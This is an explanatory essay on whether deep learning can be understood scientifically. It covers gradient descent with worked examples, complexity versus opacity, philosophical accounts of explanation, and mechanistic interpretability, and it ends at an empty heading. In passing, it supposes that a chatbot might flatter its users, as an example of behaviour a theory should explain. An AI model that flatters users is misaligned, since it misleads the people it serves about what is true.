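# Whether Deep Learning Can Be Understood Scientifically

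## What is known about a neural network and what is not

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules for the task. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and a computer changes those numbers repeatedly until the function does the task well. The language models behind chatbots are made this way, as are AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

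The people who build neural networks do not understand them the way an engineer understands a bridge. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the Stanford physicist Ganguli (2026) writes of AI that "we hardly understand how it works". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, writing about language models on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, say that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this will change. Judging whether it is right requires knowing what such a theory would need to explain.

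### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and it is passed to units in the next layer. "Deep" only means that the network has many layers. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the layout of units and connections, before training starts. The weights usually begin as random numbers, and training changes them.

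The smallest network has one unit and one weight and leaves out the fixed function, so it computes f(x) = wx. Suppose its only training example has an input of 2 and a correct output, called the target, of 6. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared error, which here is (wx − 6)²/2. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 4 and the loss is 8.

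The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss changes as w grows. Calculus gives x(wx − 6), which here is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. The minus sign means that the loss falls as w rises, so w should go up. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the step size or learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 2.88. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

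Engineers train a large network the same way, but the gradient is a long list of slopes, one for each weight, and each step changes all the weights together.

A network with zero loss on its training data can still give wrong answers on new inputs. With w = 3, the little network turns an input of 5 into 15. That is correct if the rule behind the training example was "triple the number", but if the rule was "add four", the right answer is 9. A network generalises when it does well on examples it was not trained on, and engineers check this on a test set of examples held back for this.

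### Nothing hidden, and still not understood

Everything about the one-weight network is known. Each training step multiplies the distance between the weight w and 3 by 0.6, so after n steps w equals 3 − 2 × 0.6ⁿ, and its value at step fifty can be calculated without taking fifty steps. The trained network triples its input.

Networks in use are bigger. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its language model Kimi K3 for developers to download, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. The model has 2.8 trillion weights by the company's count, so reading one per second would take about 89,000 years.

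Apart from its size, a large network is as open to inspection as the small one. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients that together determine a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the objective (the loss) and the learning rule with its settings. All four are written down before training begins. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they say, and whoever runs the training can record every weight, activation and gradient along the way. The course notes *How can we develop a first-principles understanding of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2026) contrast this with a living cell, where biologists must infer the relevant variables from noisy, partial measurements and guess at the laws of motion. A network's laws of motion fit in three lines, and a researcher can stop training, change one weight and see what happens.

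A person can know a neural network's code and all its weights without understanding how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. They understand that code and teach it to students, and after training they also have every weight. But they cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

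Simon and colleagues describe the obstacle as complexity, not opacity. They call a system opaque when something that matters about it is hidden, and complex when everything is visible but the parts interact in too many ways for anyone to follow. Even a network with two weights in a row, f(x) = w₂w₁x, is slightly complex, because the slope for each weight contains the other weight, so neither weight's path makes sense on its own. A large network also has fixed functions between its layers, which keep outputs from growing in proportion to inputs, and it may have a trillion times as many weights. The data add to the difficulty because, although researchers can look at any photograph or sentence in a training set, nobody has a simple mathematical description of what photographs or sentences are like in general.

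Complexity can make even a system with one variable and one known rule hard to predict. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give an example from population biology. If this year's population is x, on a scale from 0 to 1, next year's is 4x(1 − x). A population that starts at 0.51 is about 0.53 after ten years, while one that starts at 0.52 is nearly 1. They find something similar in the training of neural networks. In a 2010 experiment by Glorot and Bengio, changing the range from which the random starting weights were drawn shifted the error on test examples by as much as 12%. In a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues, the same network trained successfully with one scheme for choosing starting weights and failed with another. Those networks are small and old by present standards, and Stein and Raidl concede that their argument depends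 on what counts as a small change. It still shows why knowing the training procedure is not enough to predict the result.

Stein and Raidl call all of this "learning opacity", and most philosophers who write on the subject use "opacity" just as broadly. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) surveys the term's various senses and cites Burrell, who separates three sources of opacity: the scale and complexity of a system, its users' lack of technical training, and secrecy by companies or states. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, is a black box because its owner keeps it private, though its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated. Kimi K3 is closer to the reverse, since its weights are public but nobody can understand its structure as a whole. It is clearer to use "opacity" for what is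 hidden and "complexity" for what is visible but too complicated to follow. Some opacity in this sense remains for outsiders, because a file of weights does not include the training data, but the difficulty for someone who has the whole training run is complexity.

The disagreement goes beyond vocabulary. Simon and colleagues think there are regularities beneath the complexity that researchers can find and state mathematically. Stein and Raidl suspect that part of the difficulty is permanent, because sensitivity to starting weights and data, and feedback between each weight and all the others, are essential to how networks learn, and a system without them would be of a different kind. Better access to networks cannot settle this, since researchers already have complete access, but whether they find simple regularities could.

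### Three things to explain

"How does deep learning work?" combines several questions, the most general of which is why training finds networks that generalise. Students in a first course often write their own version of the training procedure, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the procedure as transparent for that reason. But a person can follow the procedure exactly without knowing why it finds networks that generalise.

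Different weights can fit the same training data but give different answers on new inputs. Take a network with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 6. Weights of 3 and 0 fit it perfectly, as do 0 and 6, or 2 and 2. On the new inputs 1 and 1, these networks give 3, 6 and 4, and the training example does not determine which is right. Gradient descent started from zero arrives at weights of 2.4 and 1.2. Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares. Large networks often have more weights than they need to fit their data, so a vast number of settings would do equally well in training, and many of those would be useless on new data. Training tends to find good ones, but Simon and colleagues note that the classical theories of learning, which work well for simpler methods, neither guarantee nor explain this.

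Training seldom gets stuck at a high loss, though this was not obvious in advance. Ganguli offers an intuition from physics for why this is so. In a space with a billion directions, training gets stuck at a point only if the loss rises in every direction from it. That is extremely unlikely except where the loss is already near its lowest, so elsewhere there is nearly always a direction that lowers it. Ganguli suggests that this may play a key role, but it does not answer the question about generalisation.

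One can also ask how a given trained network computes its answers, regardless of how it was trained. A computer can print every multiplication by which a network turns a photograph into the label "cat". A reader of the printout could not tell whether the network had relied on the cat's ears or on the sofa it was lying on, though some people hold that nothing would remain to be understood. An answer would identify the steps that determine the output and explain what each contributes. Simon and colleagues compare this research to biology and their own study of training to physics.

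Another question is why a network behaves as it does across situations. Gyges observes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that language models tend to work better for polite users than for rude ones, though no engineer wrote that into the code. Ganguli describes how a change to a picture too slight for a person to see can make an image classifier get it completely wrong. Both are patterns over many inputs, and a good explanation of them would help predict what the network will do in cases nobody has tried.

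In the one-weight network, these questions have practically the same answer, because "it triples its input" describes both the calculation and the behaviour, and the formula for w covers the training. In a large network, answering one question can leave the others unanswered. A researcher might trace every step by which a language model adds two numbers and still not know whether the model flatters its users. A general theory of why training works might not explain how any particular network recognises a cat.

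Philosophers of science who write about opacity often also ask whether people can learn about the world from a network's predictions. Here the network is an instrument for understanding something else, such as a disease or a star. Doboszewski and Elder discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide group of radio telescopes that makes images of black holes. Its data arrive faster than astronomers can analyse them (the image of one black hole published in 2024 uses observations from 2018), and machine learning could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that such a method is reliable without knowing how it works internally, as long as other methods provide independent checks. They do see a problem for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but they attribute it to the physical simulations from which a network would learn, not to the network. *Deep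 Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) makes a related argument with an example from mathematics. A network helped mathematicians notice a relation between properties of knots, which they then proved themselves, so the result does not depend on trusting the network.

The conditions for learning from a network in this way are still in dispute. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) examines the philosopher Emily Sullivan's influential view that a network yields only possible explanations until researchers have reduced their doubts about how it relates to what it models. Resolving the dispute either way will not explain much about deep learning itself, because an astronomer can have good reason to trust an image without knowing how the network produced it.

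### What "traditional science" means

In traditional science, researchers propose a hypothesis and test it with controlled experiments, in which they change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They hope to find a law or a mechanism that a person can grasp. The one-weight network is simple enough to show the whole procedure. Someone who has watched w go from 1 to 1.8 to 2.28 might guess that a training step always leaves 0.6 of the remaining distance to the answer. Changing only the step size, from 0.1 to 0.2, shows that the guess is wrong, because w then jumps from 1 to 2.6, which leaves 0.2 of the distance. A better law is that each step multiplies the distance by 1 minus four times the step size. It follows that a step size of 0.25 should reach the answer in one step, and that any step size above 0.5 should move w further from the answer every time. Both predictions are correct. With a step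 size above 0.5, each step overshoots the answer by more than the previous error.

Large neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Researchers can repeat a training run with a single change and measure whatever they like, which almost no biologist or economist can do. It is less certain that they can find laws a person can grasp. Dean Ball's essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes the physicist Stephen Wolfram on traditional science's old assumption that once the rules of a system are known, its behavior is fairly easy to predict. Wolfram thinks many systems break this assumption because the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Ball expects that neural networks will never be perfectly explainable for much the same reason. If he is right, researchers might have to settle for an explanation that fits only one network, or one so long that only a machine could check it. Either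 would be a departure from science in the traditional sense.

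## What counts as explaining and understanding a network

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation is. A description of a network can count as an explanation on one account but not on another. The main accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same question: why did a network label a photograph "cat"?

A small network might have one unit that responds to pointed ears and another that responds to sofas, each with an activation between 0 and 1. The last unit multiplies the ear activation by 3, adds the sofa activation, and gives the label "cat" if the total is above 2. A photograph of a cat on a sofa produces an activation of 1 in both units, so the total is 4 and the label is "cat". We don't know in advance what the units in a real network respond to, and finding out is a large part of explaining the network.

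### Laws, mechanisms, causes and patterns

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. In one of Hempel's examples, a car radiator cracked overnight because it was full of water, the temperature fell below freezing, and water expands when it freezes. For the photograph, one could deduce "cat" from the pixels and the weights by arithmetic. The deduction is valid, but it probably lacks a law, because "this network turns these inputs into these outputs" describes a single object. A deduction from the laws of electricity and the state of every transistor in the computer would meet Hempel's standard, but it would be far longer than the arithmetic and would not refer to ears or cats.

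Hempel's account also allows explanations to include irrelevant facts. In a well-known counterexample from the 1960s, someone casts a spell on some salt and puts it in water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this salt will dissolve, but the spell did nothing. Similarly, the imaginary network gives the label "cat" to every photograph with clear pointed ears and a sofa. That generalization is true and the label follows from it, but the ears alone would have been enough.

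Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver started from biology, where researchers seldom cite laws. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) they describe a mechanism as parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change from start to finish. On their account, one would explain the label by saying that the ears activate the ear unit, and that the last unit multiplies this activation by 3, which takes the total past 2. "Photographs with pointed ears get the label 'cat'" would not be enough, even if it had no exceptions, because it leaves out how the ears lead to the label. They let a description stop at whatever parts the researchers in a field treat as basic, so a biologist may stop at molecules and ignore quarks. Researchers who study networks have not yet agreed on what their basic parts are.

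James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation tells us what would have happened if things had been different. We can test this by intervening. Editing the sofa out of the photograph lowers the total from 4 to 3 and leaves the label unchanged, while covering the ears instead lowers the total from 4 to 1 and changes the label. So the ears explain the label and the sofa does not, which we can learn without looking inside the network.

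Interventions can mislead if researchers make them only one at a time. Suppose the network multiplied the sofa activation by 3 as well. Removing either the ears or the sofa would then leave a total of 3, so neither would seem to matter, although removing both would change the label. Researchers can avoid this mistake by removing the sofa first and then testing whether the ears make a difference. Woodward's account also allows many correct answers to the same question. The label depended on the ears, but also on the weight of 3, the threshold of 2 and the training data that produced both numbers. The answer someone wants depends on the comparison they have in mind, such as why this photograph got the label and another did not.

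Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that science explains by unification, that is, by deriving many different facts with a few patterns of reasoning. Newton's laws explain so much because the same kind of calculation works for planets, tides and falling apples. On this view, the story about the ears becomes a good explanation if similar stories, in which units for parts feed units for whole objects, account for many other labels and other networks. One pattern does fit every network, since the output can always be derived by applying the network's function to the input. The philosopher Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, considers this similarity too superficial to unify anything, because the function is different each time. He contrasts it with the equations of fluid flow, which help explain the weather and also apply to completely different systems. A drawback of Kitcher's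 view is that a trick used by only one network would unify little, yet it would still be what produced that network's label.

### Explanation and understanding

An explanation can exist without anyone understanding it. One example is the complete record of the arithmetic a network performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. Every network has such a record for every input, but it seldom helps anyone understand the network.

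According to Michael Strevens, a person understands something when they grasp a correct explanation of it. Henk de Regt adds that the explanation must rest on an intelligible theory, and he counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can see some of its consequences without exact calculation. Someone who has grasped that ears count three times as much as sofas can tell at once that covering the ears will affect the total more than removing the sofa, while someone who has only memorised the sentence "it was because of the ears" cannot. Alison Hills defines understanding partly by such abilities, including explaining the matter in one's own words and working out what would happen in a similar case.

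These abilities are a better guide to understanding than the feeling of having understood. Beisbart notes J. D. Trout's warning that people also had this feeling about past "explanations" that explain very little by current standards.

Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. The sentence "it triples its input" replaces an endless list of inputs and outputs, and a person who knows it can reconstruct any part of the list. A list of random numbers has no such summary, so there is nothing in it to understand. But compression alone is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is a zip file, which is shorter than the original but generally no easier to understand.

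A short explanation usually leaves things out and may even be false. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by assuming that its molecules have no size and do not attract each other, though both assumptions are false. Philosophers disagree about why this works. Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they can contribute to understanding without being true. Strevens thinks they are harmless because they concern details that make no difference to the result.

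The imaginary network also has a convenient falsehood, the rule that "the label is 'cat' when the ear activation is above two-thirds". This ignores the sofa, but it gives the right answer whenever the ears are clearly visible or completely absent. It fails for a cat on a sofa with its ears half hidden. The ear activation is then 0.5, so the rule predicts no label, but the sofa brings the total to 2.5 and the network labels the image "cat". Someone who knows when the rule fails understands the network fairly well, but anyone who takes it for the whole truth will eventually be surprised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. How much precision is enough depends on the purpose, and a safety guarantee requires more than satisfying idle curiosity.

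### The strange science

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain trained networks by what happens inside them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network alone. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot is a larger system that picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, and it may also use a search engine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave such systems to other kinds of research. They admit that explaining the network may not be enough to explain the system, especially when several networks work together.

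An explanation is "ontic" if the things it mentions exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of one that fails this test is that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. The explanation gives a cause for each step, but the aether does not exist. An explanation that mentions an "ear unit" is ontic only if something in the network represents ears, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi test this with three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activations must carry information about ears. Second, the network must use that information, so that its labels get worse when a researcher removes it. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent an animal's ears. If a researcher copies them from a cat photograph into the network while it processes a photograph of a floppy-eared dog, the network should become more likely to treat the dog as having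 pointed ears.

Taken strictly, the ontic condition seems to rule out the false but useful assumptions made in physics, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that rely on idealisations. Yet they also say that the best explanation depends on how much precision someone needs. These positions are consistent if an explanation may omit real parts of the network but may not include parts that do not exist.

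A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect with no gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because heat makes its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. Hempel would also accept "the rod expanded because metals expand when heated", but that leaves out the steps in between. The definition also excludes explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is there to pump blood", and mere correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks.

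Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. Someone can test the claim "the network relied on the ears" by covering the ears in the image and checking whether the network's output changes. The claim "the network sensed that this was a cat" is not falsifiable unless its proponent says what would count against it.

The definition combines Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms with Woodward's account of causes. It excludes explanation by general law, so even an accurate formula for predicting a network's average loss from its size would not count as mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean this as a boundary between fields and do not claim that work outside it is worth less.

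They call interpretability "the strange science" because it applies the methods of traditional natural science to objects that are both artificial and mathematical. Mathematicians usually study such objects by proving theorems, but interpretability researchers observe, guess and experiment, as biologists do, even though they already have the network's exact formula. Physicists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, whereas these researchers start with the mathematics and use experiments to find out what it does.

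### The assumption that there is something to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case on a premise they call the Explanatory View. They hold that a network that generalises already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations on its learned representations. Researchers can then recover this explanation rather than invent one.

The premise gives them a standard of correctness that goes beyond matching outputs. Take two networks that receive two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one input is 1. The first network adds the inputs and subtracts twice the activation of a unit that detects when both are 1. The second adds the activations of two units, one that detects when only the first input is 1 and one that detects when only the second input is 1. A description of the first network's method would be "behaviourally faithful" to the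 second network, because both give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs. It would not be "explanatorily faithful", which requires the steps of the explanation to match the activations at each layer.

To support the premise, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science. Philosophers have long argued that theories that make accurate new predictions are probably at least roughly true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, so what networks have learned probably corresponds to something in the world. They also apply the argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and passes tests by intervention, it is probably close to what the network does.

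The second use of the argument is more convincing than the first. A network could also succeed with ten thousand rough rules, each right for some photographs, and its success would be no miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". They reply that researchers have found genuine algorithms in at least some networks, including one that does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). This shows that some networks contain a compact explanation, but not that a large language model contains one for most of what it does.

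If the premise is false, the full list of the network's arithmetic is the only thing inside it that an explanation could be faithful to. Researchers could still build simple models that match many of the network's outputs, but if two models matched equally well, they could not call one right and the other wrong. Such explanations would be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "just-so stories".

Even if the premise is true, people might be unable to understand what they recover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that affect what a network does but that nobody can translate into human terms. If a network's behaviour depends mostly on these, they say, mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that it does not. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to a system's behaviour, given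 enough time and good tools, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form, and they limit both to systems of a certain "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define. Until somebody does, it is hard to say what would refute the principle.

They do suggest that the length of an understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs. But this is a weak requirement. A length equal to the square root of the number of weights would meet it, and for a network the size of Kimi K3 that is about 1.7 million items. That would be an enormous compression, but still too much for a person to hold in mind.

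### What a person needs in order to understand

Philosophers have not settled what "interpretability" means, and *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) puts clarifying the term first among philosophers' tasks in this area.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have also argued against Emily Sullivan's view that scientists can use a network to understand the world without understanding the network, once its link to the world is well supported. Her examples include Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from health records. Räz and Beisbart object that she leaves out "how-actually" explanations, which identify what actually produced an outcome and not just what could have. Beisbart grants that doctors can learn from Deep Patient which entries in the records go with which diseases. He counts this as some understanding of the subject, but it does not explain why a particular patient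 is ill. To explain that, researchers would at least have to find out which entries led to the prediction.

In his 2025 paper, Beisbart sets out conditions for understanding why something is the case. He models them on the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and keeps them general enough to suit Hempel, Kitcher and philosophers who favour causes or mechanisms. The person must have an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the fact in question. It must contain something like a law, cause, mechanism or unifying pattern, and nothing irrelevant. It must also be correct, at least in its central respects, though it may be highly idealised. The person must accept the explanation, have good reason to accept it, and be able to draw conclusions from it about other cases.

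Beisbart tests these conditions on scientists who have trained a network and know little else about it. In one of his examples, researchers trained 32 networks to forecast the weather, with results only slightly worse than those of a leading European forecasting centre. A scientist who runs such a network may have good reason to believe that there will be a storm. But she does not know whether the network uses anything like the laws of fluid flow, so she has no explanation to accept or to reason with. The network's success does not show that it uses such laws, because it may have picked up correlations that happen to work. The scientist could run the network on altered inputs to see what would change, but Beisbart replies that any understanding would then belong to the scientist and the computer together, while his question is about the scientist.

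In another of Beisbart's examples, researchers do know what a network contains. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the orbits of the planets and found that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed its connections to stand for forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

He wrote the conditions with storms and orbits in mind, but they apply equally well to the "cat" label. Someone who guesses that the ears led the network to choose the label may have a correct explanation but has no good reason to accept it. With the full record of the network's arithmetic, a person has every reason to accept that record, but most of it is irrelevant to the label, and they cannot use it to predict what would happen if the cat turned its head. Someone who has covered the ears in many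 photographs, found the ear unit and switched it off could meet all the conditions.

### The objection that people already understand networks

Some cognitive scientists and philosophers think it is a mistake to say that nobody understands networks. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) discuss "mysterianism", the view that people cannot understand the human mind, and argue that a similar attitude to machines that people designed and built is "inappropriate at best". Experts know a network's structure, its purpose and the function it is supposed to approximate. They often cannot predict what it will do, but Guest and colleagues say the same is true of pendulums and databases, which experts do understand. Guest and colleagues also think that "understanding" has no technical meaning in this debate, and that people use the word to sell AI by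 making it seem mysterious.

In one argument, Guest and colleagues start from a single unit, which does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They ask what changes when there are hundreds or thousands of units, if experts understand one. In a reply to the preprint, kripken (2026), a blogger with a background in computer science and neuroscience, answers that many units together can do things no single unit can.

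A single unit cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose it could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, by switching on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so b cannot be above zero. It has to switch on when only one input is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero. Then their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is above zero too. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off. Networks with more units can do the task in more than one way, as the two described earlier show. A person could therefore know exactly how each unit works and what the network is for, and still not know which method it uses.

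Anyone can find the method in a network that small by reading the weights. In a large network, even the complete record of the arithmetic fails Beisbart's conditions. Guest and colleagues could argue from the small case that a large network also takes only patience to read, but more patience would only produce more of that record.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between a system's purpose, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Kripken agrees that experts know a network's purpose and how its parts work, but says they don't know its algorithm. He compares this to playing against a chess program. Knowing that the program plays chess and having the computer on the table wouldn't help an opponent win, but knowing that it searches only three moves ahead would, because it would miss a threat that takes four.

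Guest and colleagues do accept that the data compressed in networks is unknown. Kripken replies that this amounts to the same thing, because there are many ways to compress data and each is an algorithm. He uses an example from the writer Ted Chiang, in which the best way to shrink a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. To learn what the compressed file contained, someone would have to discover that it was a calculator, and they would then also know how it handles sums that were never in the original file.

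Part of the dispute is about the word "understanding". Kripken accepts how Guest and colleagues use it but thinks scientists also use it in other valid ways. He agrees with them that not knowing how networks work is no reason to think networks are conscious. The word also has technical meanings, which philosophers such as de Regt, Hills and Beisbart have spelled out. By their standards, people who know a network's rules and purpose understand what kind of machine it is, but not yet why it labelled a particular photograph "cat".

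The comparison with pendulums shows that a person can understand a system without being able to predict it. Kripken accepts this for a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another and moves chaotically, but he thinks a gas is a better comparison for a large network. Physicists knew how individual particles move and collide well before they understood how very large numbers of them behave together. To explain a gas, they needed quantities such as temperature and pressure, which a single particle does not have.

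## Whether a higher-level description can explain

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that an explanation can improve when it leaves out detail. His example was a square peg, slightly less than an inch wide, that goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole of the same width. The peg and the board are rigid, and the peg's opposite corners are about 1.3 inches apart, so they catch on the edge of the round hole. A physicist could in principle list the position and speed of every atom and calculate, for each path the peg might take, that it never gets through. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. It would cover only one peg and obscure the fact that matters. The explanation based on shape covers pegs of wood, steel and plastic, and anyone who understands it can tell that a round hole 1.4 inches wide would be big enough.

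The temperature of a gas leaves out even more. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, far too many to follow, but temperature depends only on the average energy of their motion. In a sealed, rigid tank, the pressure rises in proportion to the temperature above absolute zero, so heating the tank from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by a tenth. Practically any arrangement of the molecules with the same average energy would give the same pressure.

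### Why leaving things out can help

Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in 1974 about the "special sciences", by which he meant every science except basic physics. According to Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins with less silver in them and keep the others. Money can be coins, shells or paper, and no category in physics covers all of these and nothing else. Anyone who tried to restate the law in physical terms would end up with an endless list of alternatives and lose sight of what they have in common. Similarly, if engineers train the same network twice from different random starting weights, they get different final weights even if both networks end up using the same method, and a description in terms of weights would miss that similarity.

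Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that this kind of variety should make us doubt the higher-level law. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a thousand tests on jadeite give us no evidence about nephrite. Likewise, he saw no reason to expect the things we call money to behave alike if they have nothing physical in common. Fodor answered in 1997 that such things often do behave alike, and admitted that he didn't know why. Researchers can at least test whether what they find in one network also holds in another.

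In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that knowing those laws lets anyone work out what large collections of particles will do. One of his examples is ammonia, a small, pyramid-shaped molecule that turns inside out tens of billions of times a second and so has no lasting orientation. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is too large to flip, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Chemists need the concept of handedness to explain how sugars behave, and nobody would have thought of it by studying ammonia. Anderson believed that each step up in scale calls for new concepts like this.

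A description can also leave out too much. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "It was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, and "it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon ignores green. Yablo calls a cause that includes enough and no more "proportional", and here the proportional cause is that the triangle was red. The same standard applies to the imaginary network that labels a picture "cat" when three times its ear activation plus its sofa activation is above 2. For a picture without a sofa, "the ear activation was 0.93" is too specific and "the picture showed an animal" is too general. The proportional cause is that the ear activation was above two-thirds.

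Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that, roughly, a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. We can therefore predict that it will move 100 cells in 400 steps, without applying the rule to any cell. The prediction fails if the glider runs into something. Dennett thought people could reasonably disagree about how many such errors to accept for the sake of simplicity, and that two different patterns in the same data could both be real.

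Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that the atom-by-atom account of the peg is still an explanation, and that Putnam rejected it only because the details didn't interest him. Sober may be right about the peg, but no person can use the complete account of a large network. A more serious difficulty is that in all these examples somebody had already found the right things to leave out. The examples show that a higher-level description can explain a system, but not that every system has one.

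### Levels of description for a network

Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which we can understand a machine, and uses a cash register as one example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds, and addition suits shopping because the order in which goods reach the till should not affect the bill. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, such as starting with the rightmost digit and carrying. The implementation level covers the gears or transistors that carry out those steps. Marr compared trying to understand vision by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

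Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a neural network's weights, its multiplications and the computer chips it runs on at the implementation level. They want explanations at the higher levels, detailed enough for someone to turn into a working program.

Simon and colleagues divide the subject differently, into three sciences. The physics, which they call learning mechanics, studies training. The biology, mechanistic interpretability, studies the features and circuits of trained networks. The psychology studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They think researchers will probably need all three, since a theory of training would be too low-level for answering questions about meaning. One reason is that nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. In a footnote, they call the three sciences "roughly analogous" to Marr's levels, with physics corresponding to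 implementation, biology to the algorithm, and psychology to what the machine computes.

The analogy works for biology but fits physics badly. Marr's implementation level is the most detailed, whereas learning mechanics leaves out nearly all the detail. Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse statistics such as average loss, because a map at full resolution "would be the size of the world". A formula for average loss is further from the individual weights than a description of a circuit is. Learning mechanics is also about how a network forms, while Marr's levels all describe a finished machine at work. Simon and colleagues make a better comparison elsewhere, when they hope that learning mechanics will help make sense of trained networks the way evolution helps make sense of living things.

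Psychology also fits Marr's computational level badly, because that level includes the reason a computation suits its task. If a chatbot tends to flatter its users, that is part of its psychology, but we could not work it out by analysing the task of answering questions. The designer of a cash register decides that it will add, but the engineers who train a network choose only a loss and some data, so the network may not learn the function they wanted. The one-weight network learned to triple its input from an example that fitted "add four" just as well. "What the network computes" could therefore mean either the function its makers intended or the one it learned, which are the same in Marr's cash register example.

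### Testing a description by swapping activations

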